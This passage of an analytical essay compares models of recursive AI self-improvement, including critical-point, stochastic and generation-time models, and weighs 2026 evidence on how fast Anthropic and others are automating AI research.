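The two most dramatic scenarios start above the critical point today, which is a strong assumption. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that today's feedback is still too weak to sustain itself. Burtsev says that no direct evidence determines the main settings of his model and that the scenarios are not forecasts. The 24 years without feedback come from surveys in which experts put AGI around 2050, and he chose the half-year delay because it seemed plausible.

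Hardware limits can slow a surge without lowering R_AI. In one of Burtsev's examples, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the available supply grows by about a quarter each year. If the supply is eight times what AGI needs when the software is ready, hardware delays neither step. If it is twice what AGI needs, hardware delays superintelligence, and if it is three-quarters of what AGI needs, hardware delays both.

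#### New approaches

Burtsev's limit applies to one approach to AI, so a new type of model or training method could raise it. For example, suppose capability has reached 0.5 in the weakly supercritical scenario, where R_AI has fallen to about 0.74. If a breakthrough then doubled the limit from 1 to 2, R_AI would jump to about 2.2 and a new surge would begin.

A series of such breakthroughs would look much like the bursts of the sandpile, with R rising above one, falling below it as ideas ran out, and then rising again. But repeated small pushes keep bringing a sandpile back to its threshold, while in Burtsev's model neither the timing nor the size of breakthroughs depends on how far R_AI is from one. R_AI could therefore stay below one for decades or jump far above it, and the model gives no reason to expect surges of every size.

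A temporary acceleration is possible only in a model where each doubling of the level of technology makes ideas harder to find by a larger factor than the last. Many economic models assume that this factor is constant, which rules out a temporary acceleration before the researcher looks at any data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines an explosion as a sustained acceleration to exclude temporary ones, but in its model an acceleration that starts never stops.

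#### Laboratories that feed each other

Improvements also spread between laboratories through papers, shared software and people who change jobs. Suppose that, measured against the hardening each faces, a unit of lead in any of three laboratories produces 0.7 units in the same laboratory and 0.2 in each of the other two. Each laboratory is subcritical on its own, but each unit produces a total of 1.1 units, so the group is supercritical, which measuring R inside one company would not show.

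Burtsev simulates three arrangements of this kind, which all start from the weakly supercritical scenario:

| Arrangement | Research effort | Delay | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories that share little | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange between laboratories | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition between blocs | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

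In the table, open exchange moves from AGI to superintelligence fastest, even with a third less effort than global competition. Secrecy between laboratories would thus lower R, but only slightly if a single laboratory is near the critical point by itself, as the leading one is in the closed arrangement. Burtsev invented all the transfer rates, so the table shows that sharing can matter more than effort, but not how much it matters in reality.

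### What chance changes

Burtsev's model treats progress as smooth, but real improvements arrive irregularly. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds this randomness to a standard model of AI doing its own research. In its version, improvements arrive at random times, each multiplies capability by some factor, and higher capability makes the next one arrive sooner on average.

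The outcome depends on a ratio r, the returns to extra research effort divided by the rate at which ideas get harder to find. It plays the same role as R_AI. If r is above one, capability is certain to become infinite in a finite time, which Li and colleagues call an explosion. If r is one or less, this never happens. Both results hold regardless of the size of the improvements. Infinite capability is impossible, so the model stops describing reality at that point.

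Li and colleagues illustrate this with an r of 1.386, which they take from a working paper by Chan and others. If every improvement doubles capability and the first takes 4.5 months on average, the next takes 3.4 months, the one after that 2.6, and so on. The infinite series adds up to 19 months. Chance can move the date a long way, especially when progress comes in a few large steps:

| Each improvement raises capability by | Mean months to explosion | 90% range | Chance within a year |
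|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | practically none |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 900% (a tenfold rise) | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

This model is relevant to Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky about lumpy progress. In the model, many small steps do not prevent an explosion, but they make its date predictable. Large steps make both an early and a late explosion more likely.

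As the date approaches, the uncertainty about the time left shrinks only in proportion to the time left. With doubling-sized improvements, the time left averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. A government that needed 12 months to respond and wanted a 95% chance of being ready would have to start while doublings still took at least 5.6 months on average. In the example above, doublings start at 4.5 months, so it would be too late to have that chance.

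Uncertainty about r is a bigger problem. One published estimate puts it between 0.73 and 2.09 with 90% probability, a range with values on both sides of the threshold. Li and colleagues fit a log-normal distribution to that range and get a 74% chance that r is above one. In those cases the median wait is 17 months, but 15% of the waits last longer than five years and 7% longer than ten. The mean wait is infinite, because an r barely above one can delay the explosion almost indefinitely. Li and colleagues point out that this calculation doesn't validate the range.

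#### Too late to tell

Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. They make the task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the initial rate, and knows exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next one if progress were accelerating.

For small steps, the number of improvements needed to get the answer right 95% of the time is about 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3), where ℓ is the proportional speed-up per improvement. With steps of 1%, ℓ is about 0.0039 and the formula gives about 129, close to the exact value of 130. The evidence grows with the cube of the number of improvements, because each one adds an observation and also increases the difference in speed.

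| Each improvement raises capability by | Improvements needed | Mean months until then | Mean months left before explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If capability advances by doublings, the observer reaches this 95% accuracy only when, on average, less than two months remain. Real observers would do worse with the same record, because they would not know the initial rate or the speed-up in advance and because checking repeatedly would increase the risk of false alarms. Li and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that not knowing the initial rate would raise the number of improvements needed by about 60%. But a laboratory has information that this observer lacks, such as the share of its research done by AI systems.

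### Many starts

In a branching process, a cascade with R slightly above one usually dies out by chance. In the model of Li and colleagues, however, chance can only delay the explosion, because they assume that improvements are permanent and that the next one always arrives eventually.

Repeated starts remove much of the protection that chance gives in a branching process. At R = 1.01, each cascade has about a 2% chance of never stopping, so the chance that at least one of 100 independent cascades never stops is

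1 − 0.9803^100 ≈ 86%

About 35 cascades are enough for even odds of a runaway. If R stays above one and new cascades keep starting, a runaway will eventually happen, though its timing is random. A field that starts 100 new lines of work a month would probably start a runaway cascade within the first month, although it would be hard to recognize for hundreds of generations.

This calculation assumes that R stays at 1.01 and that the cascades do not affect one another, for example by competing for computers. In the toy model with c = 0.001, the first large cascade would push R below one and so die out. A cascade needs a few hundred live members before it is safe from dying out by chance, and a single generation of 300 would lower R from 1.01 to about 0.72. Even a small correction per improvement is enough to stop a runaway when R is so close to one, whereas a cascade that started with an R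 of 2 or 3 could grow much further before the corrections brought R below one.

### How short a generation can get

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the speed of a runaway would depend mostly on the generation time, meaning how long one trip around the feedback loop takes, from an AI system to the better system it helps to build. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker works the same way. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to travel between them.

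Many models of an intelligence explosion leave out this delay and let every gain feed back instantly. Capability can then reach infinity by a fixed date, so that its graph has a vertical asymptote. In Ord's version, where the feedback arrives in steps, a graph with a vertical asymptote requires two things:

1. The generation times must shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time.
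2. The gains per generation must add up to infinity.

For example, suppose that each generation doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next one takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and infinitely many generations take four years in total. The researcher Ray Solomonoff described this case in 1985. Now suppose that the first generation takes a year, the second takes half a year, the third takes a third of a year, and so on. This series has no finite sum, so capability doesn't become infinite in a finite time, however much it grows in each generation.

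The second case would be alarming too. There would be 82 generations in the first five years and about 12,400 in the first ten, by which time one generation would take about 43 minutes. Only one of the two curves has an asymptote, but people living through them might see little difference.

Ord thinks generation times probably have a minimum. Designing a new chip-making technology takes decades, and improving the main stage of training takes months. An AI system could rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but the gains would soon run out if the system itself never changed. He describes a plausible course in which progress speeds up while AI replaces people in the loop, settles at a fast exponential rate once the generation time reaches its minimum, and levels off as capability nears some limit.

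Li and colleagues get a similar result from a model in which improvements help research only after a fixed delay. In this model no explosion happens, whatever the value of r. Yet with a delay of three months and r at 1.386, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that stage, a system 100 times better than today's would be 10,000 times better after about half a year and 100 million times better after another half year. Their theorem rules out reaching infinite capability in finite time, but it doesn't imply that takeoff would be slow or safe. Ord makes the same point with a simple tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of ordinary progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

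A minimum generation time limits how fast a supercritical process can grow, as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's reactor. It leaves time for something else to stop the process, but it does not bring R back to one either.

#### Why past growth can't settle it

Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can prove or exclude an asymptote without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve, because faster growth later can make up for slow growth earlier. If an AI's capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, and the pattern continued, it would never reach an asymptote, although under many economic models such growth would be a sign that one was approaching. He recommends tracking how far and how quickly generation times fall, and suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report them.

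He also warns about the choice of measure. An AI system's average time between mistakes goes to infinity when its success rate reaches 100%, but the system might still be poor at anything the test left out.

### Assumptions and outcomes

The models give different outcomes mainly because they treat R differently after a large number of improvements.

| What happens to R as improvements accumulate | Other assumptions | Outcome | Model |
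|---|---|---|---|
| It falls below one, and a slow outside drive raises it again | The drive is slow compared with the cascades and never stops | Bursts that end, with R hovering near one | Toy model with positive c |
| It falls below one and stays there | R was above one for some time | A single surge, then slower progress | Burtsev, fixed limit |
| It falls below one until a breakthrough raises it | Breakthroughs arrive from time to time | Separate surges, whose sizes depend on the breakthroughs | Burtsev, moving limit |
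| It stays above one | New cascades keep starting, or improvements are never lost | Runaway growth | Branching process with fixed R; Li and colleagues |
| It keeps rising | Each improvement helps research more than it uses up ideas | Runaway growth that speeds up | Toy model with negative c |

Ord's condition on generation times applies to the last two rows. It determines whether runaway growth would approach a vertical asymptote or only become extremely fast.

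The single surge requires the fewest assumptions. R has to be above one for a while, and then ideas or some other input have to become scarce enough to end the surge. Most people in this debate expect that scarcity eventually. The single surge is also the least informative outcome, because it could add a few years of progress or carry AI far beyond human ability, depending on how much room there was for improvement.

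Bursts of every size also require ideas to run out quickly enough to stop each burst, and something independent of AI research to keep renewing them slowly. Computing power and new approaches to AI might do this today, since people still build the chip factories and make most of the conceptual breakthroughs. If AI systems began to do both, the renewal would no longer be slow or independent. It would grow with the number of improvements, which in the toy model lowers c and could make it negative. Advances in AI that made bursts larger could therefore also remove the mechanism that ended them.

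## What the record of AI progress shows so far

Which of the last section's models fits AI research depends on how strongly better AI speeds up further research and whether capability has risen in small steps or a few large jumps. Much of the evidence uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research organization Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many benchmarks.

### How strong the feedback would have to be

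Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration of AI progress self-sustaining if it needs no growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power. In their model, this depends on a loop with three links:

1. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, so a developer needs less computing power to train an equally good model.
2. More efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable.
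3. More capable AI systems add to research effort.

Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The product of the three elasticities is the strength of the feedback. It plays the same role as R, with the same threshold at one.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. In Epoch's data, tripling computing power adds about seven ECI points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling efficiency adds the same. The remaining factor is AI's effect on research effort, which nobody has measured well. For the product to exceed one, each extra ECI point must raise research effort by at least 15%.

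Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples and AI gains seven points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, effort also roughly triples, which is enough to triple efficiency again. If each point adds only 9%, effort rises 1.9-fold, and later rounds raise efficiency by factors of 1.9, 1.4, 1.2 and so on, for a total gain of about 12-fold before the chain stops.

The 9% is their rough estimate for recent years. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Its later Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In between, Anthropic's staff said that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which gives a feedback strength of 0.56.

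#### How firm the estimate is

The result changes a great deal with the inputs. The table below recalculates it with other figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Strength of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold (their calculation) | Threefold | 0.56 |
| Twofold (the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers) | Threefold | 0.28 |
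| Fourfold | Tenfold (the highest estimate they cite) | 1.18 |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Labour is also only one input to research, so making people four times as productive raises total research effort less than fourfold.

The tenfold figure fits poorly with the other numbers. It would add about 15 points a year even if computing power did not grow, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that computing power grows four- to fivefold a year. Yet Anthropic's models gained only 15.5 points a year in total until the release of Claude Opus 4.5, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a Forecasting AI Futures essay on Anthropic's own measurements.

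A more serious problem is that 9% is an average over the whole period. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point's effect to be growing, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the effect had risen steadily from zero, it would have reached about 17% per point by the end, above the threshold. With a twofold productivity gain, the same steady rise would end at about 9%.

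AI companies also report signs that the feedback is getting stronger. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

The calculation leaves out revenue. Better AI earns more money, which buys more computing power. This would add to the feedback, though Cunningham and colleagues expect this effect to work more slowly.

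### Returns to research are not R

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider a later stage, when AI does all AI research. This is the working paper behind the ratio r = 1.386 in the last section. They write the growth of software quality A as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns ratio r is λ/β. Historical data for three areas of AI research give central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9.

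R can be below one today even if r is above one. In the loop described by Cunningham and colleagues, r corresponds to only one link, the return to research, while R is the strength of the whole feedback. The two are equal when AI does all the research, because doubling software quality then doubles the number of AI researchers that a company can run on the same computers. With today's partial automation, the remaining links multiply to about 0.56, so an r of 1.4 would give an R of about 0.8. The comparison is rough because the two groups of researchers measure effort differently.

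Chan and colleagues also calculate how fast progress would become after full automation. They average the three areas, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and therefore r = 1.386. The series of ever-shorter doublings from the last section starts with one of 4.5 months. The first nine would take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

The 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09 in the last section covers only one of the three areas. The other two have intervals of 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one area's interval lies entirely above one. Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the estimates may also be biased:

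- Computing power and software improved together, so the estimates may credit software with gains that more computing power made possible. This would make the true r lower.
- Most estimates ignore improvements made after the main stage of training, such as better use of tools. This would make it higher.
- The estimates count the authors of published papers to measure research effort, which could bias them either way.

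They agree that feedback from automation has not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but is probably getting close. But they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their agreement is not independent support.

### What Anthropic reports about itself

Anthropic publishes more figures on the automation of its own research than most companies do. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Chan and colleagues say this means Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision, and they put the share in March at 1%. They also report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

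These shares do not translate directly into speed. If the 26% took no time and all other work took as long as before, the whole would take 74% as long, and the pace would rise by 35%. Similarly, AI can write 80% of the code without making research five times faster, because researchers must also choose experiments and wait for results. But AI may also speed up the work that people still lead.

Staff surveys measure that effect more directly, but they are unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed a February risk report from Anthropic and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions and earlier METR research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

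People also disagree about how much a given productivity gain speeds up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough. On that view, if the fourfold figure were accurate, Anthropic would already be close to doubling its pace.

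### A doubling of pace

METR's staff then worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to examine the question, with access to internal data and interviews with employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate from Anthropic's version of the ECI as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it called this figure very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

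*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

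The pace of capability growth can double while the feedback stays below one. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a steady feedback of strength F, below one, multiplies the pace by 1/(1−F), which is also the formula for the mean size of a subcritical cascade. If AI caused 80% of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, it raised the pace 1.72-fold, which requires an F of 0.42. Even a tripling due entirely to AI would require an F of 0.67. The rough estimate of 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues would raise the pace 2.3-fold, which is within METR's range.

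This assumes that the earlier period had no feedback and that the pace has settled at its new level. If F were above one, the pace would also reach twice its old value but then keep rising. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only by measuring the pace again while outside inputs grow at the same rate as before. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had no confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

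Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

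#### One jump or a new trend

Some of the acceleration may have come from a single model. Forecasting AI Futures estimates from Anthropic's graph that the company's best score rose by about eight points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up depends heavily on where the faster trend starts. Growth rises 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, if the trend starts at Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4, if it starts at Opus 4.6.

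Mythos Preview may simply have been a larger model than its predecessors. If so, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump could be temporary and later models might return to a slower pace. The jump would look like a burst, but it would have come from an increase in model size rather than a chain of discoveries.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no change in the trend, but argues that METR's data on unreleased models rule this out. If he is right, the evidence favours a lasting increase in pace over a single burst, but most of that evidence comes from inside one company.

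Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts" for another reason. AI is likely to improve some parts of training much more than others. Suppose two parts of a training run each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that part's computing power to a tenth would reduce the total by 45%, and eliminating it would reduce the total by only 50%. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other part too. A series of such spurts would look like bursts even with nothing holding R near one.

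### The sizes of past steps

The public record goes back further than Anthropic's data. On the Epoch index, AI systems set a new record 22 times between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, with a median gain of 1.0 point. The two largest gains came from versions of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 and made up 34% of the total. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and other companies soon did the same with their models.

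Two of the 22 steps produced one-third of the gain, which is about what an exponential distribution, which has no heavy tail, would produce. In samples of 22 steps from such a distribution, the two largest account for 29% of the total on average, and the share typically varies by five or six percentage points. If the steps were instead the sizes of 22 critical cascades, the largest alone would account for roughly 60% on average.

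However, the two o1 models came from the same advance. If they count as one step, that step accounts for 34% of the gain in a record of 21 steps. An exponential distribution would produce a share that large only about once in 200 samples. Counting the models as one step instead of two therefore changes the result from ordinary to very unusual, and we cannot determine from the index which count is right.

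A second problem is that whether the 22 steps have a heavy tail depends on which reasonable scale is used. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as e raised to the ECI score, so each extra point multiplies capability by about 2.7. Suppose the steps in ECI points follow an exponential distribution, which has no heavy tail, with a median of 1.0. Half the steps then multiply capability by at least 2.7, a quarter by at least 7.4 and an eighth by at least 20. These factors follow a power law, which does have a heavy tail, with an exponent of about 1.7, not far from the 3/2 of a critical cascade.

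The measurement error is also larger than the typical step. Epoch AI gives GPT-4o, from May 2024, a score of 128.8 with an interval from 124.2 to 130.7, which is more than six times as wide as the median step. Some records may be lucky scores, which make the next real improvement look smaller or hide it completely. The number of steps also depends on how often companies release models. If a company splits one improvement into two releases, the record shows two small steps instead of one large one.

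Even a perfect scale would leave only 22 steps, and the standard tests cannot separate a power law from its rivals with 100.

#### A jump or a change of slope

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. It also found that the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models such as o1.

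Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several continuously steepening curves fit individual measures almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

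The two-line fit matches none of the three expectations exactly. The initial jump resembles a burst, but a burst should end with slower progress, and progress afterwards was faster. In a runaway, the second line should bend upwards, but it is straight. The result looks most like Yudkowsky's idea of an insight, which makes many later problems easier to solve.

#### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. It used the same measure for the atomic bomb, so jumps in different technologies can be compared. In 2007, for example, the best chess program's rating rose by slightly more than five years' worth of progress.

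AI Impacts had verified about five jumps equal to more than ten years of progress and knew of several other likely cases, but had not finished the investigation. It counted only measures that people cared about and that were already improving, so it excluded the first appearance of something entirely new.

Measured in years of earlier progress, the recent jumps in AI are small. The gain from Mythos Preview equaled six to nine months of earlier progress. The two o1 steps made up about a third of the gain over roughly three years, which is about one year of progress at the average rate and more at the slower rate that preceded them. This supports Hanson's expectation of many small steps, but only for the past. A list of the largest jumps also can't show how jump sizes are distributed, because nobody counted the small ones.

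### Observations that would separate the three expectations

Better evidence on whether acceleration is self-sustaining would come from watching how progress responds to changes in its inputs. If growth in computing power and staff slows, a field that depends on these inputs should slow too, while a field with self-sustaining acceleration should continue to speed up.

| Observation | Bursts | Runaway growth | Many small steps |
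|---|---|---|---|
| Pace while outside inputs grow steadily | Rises and falls back repeatedly | Keeps rising | Steady, or rises once to a new level |
| Pace when growth in outside inputs slows | Fewer bursts | Keeps rising | Falls |
| Strength of feedback | Falls after each burst, then recovers | Stays above one | Stays below one |

#### Why benchmarks and self-reports blur the picture

A benchmark can't measure progress beyond its hardest tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. A model that could handle tasks twice as long might get the same result. Runaway growth would then look like a burst that had ended, and the hidden progress would appear as a sudden jump when someone introduced harder tasks. In November 2026, METR's researchers found that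 the AI abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Benchmarks also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR warned that Anthropic's index might exaggerate real improvement for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI progress could accelerate on such tasks, which include much of coding and mathematics, without accelerating across the wider economy. Feedback strength could then exceed one for some abilities while overall progress stayed close to its old trend.

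Self-reported figures have the opposite problem, because they have no natural limit. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. If employees become more enthusiastic with each release, the polls will show acceleration even if there is none.

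Companies could provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and computers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also suggest experiments that give randomly chosen teams more labour or more computing power, although these would be expensive. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures.

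#### Counting successors directly

None of these measures shows which advance led to which. Hanson's proposed comparison of citations in AI with those in other fields would show how unequally papers are cited, but not how many successors each one has. Family trees of AI models could come closer, because many developers on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, state which existing model they adapted. Each of these adaptations is a successor with a known parent.

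Simply counting branches would give a misleading R, though. Suppose a site holds 1,000 models, and developers built 200 of them from scratch and adapted each of the other 800 from one parent. The average number of successors is 800/1,000, or 0.8. With one parent per adapted model, this average is always below one, even in a runaway, because the newest models have not had time to produce successors. An analyst would have to follow a group of older models for several generation times and leave out adaptations that only compress or reformat the original, since these add to the family without advancing the technology.
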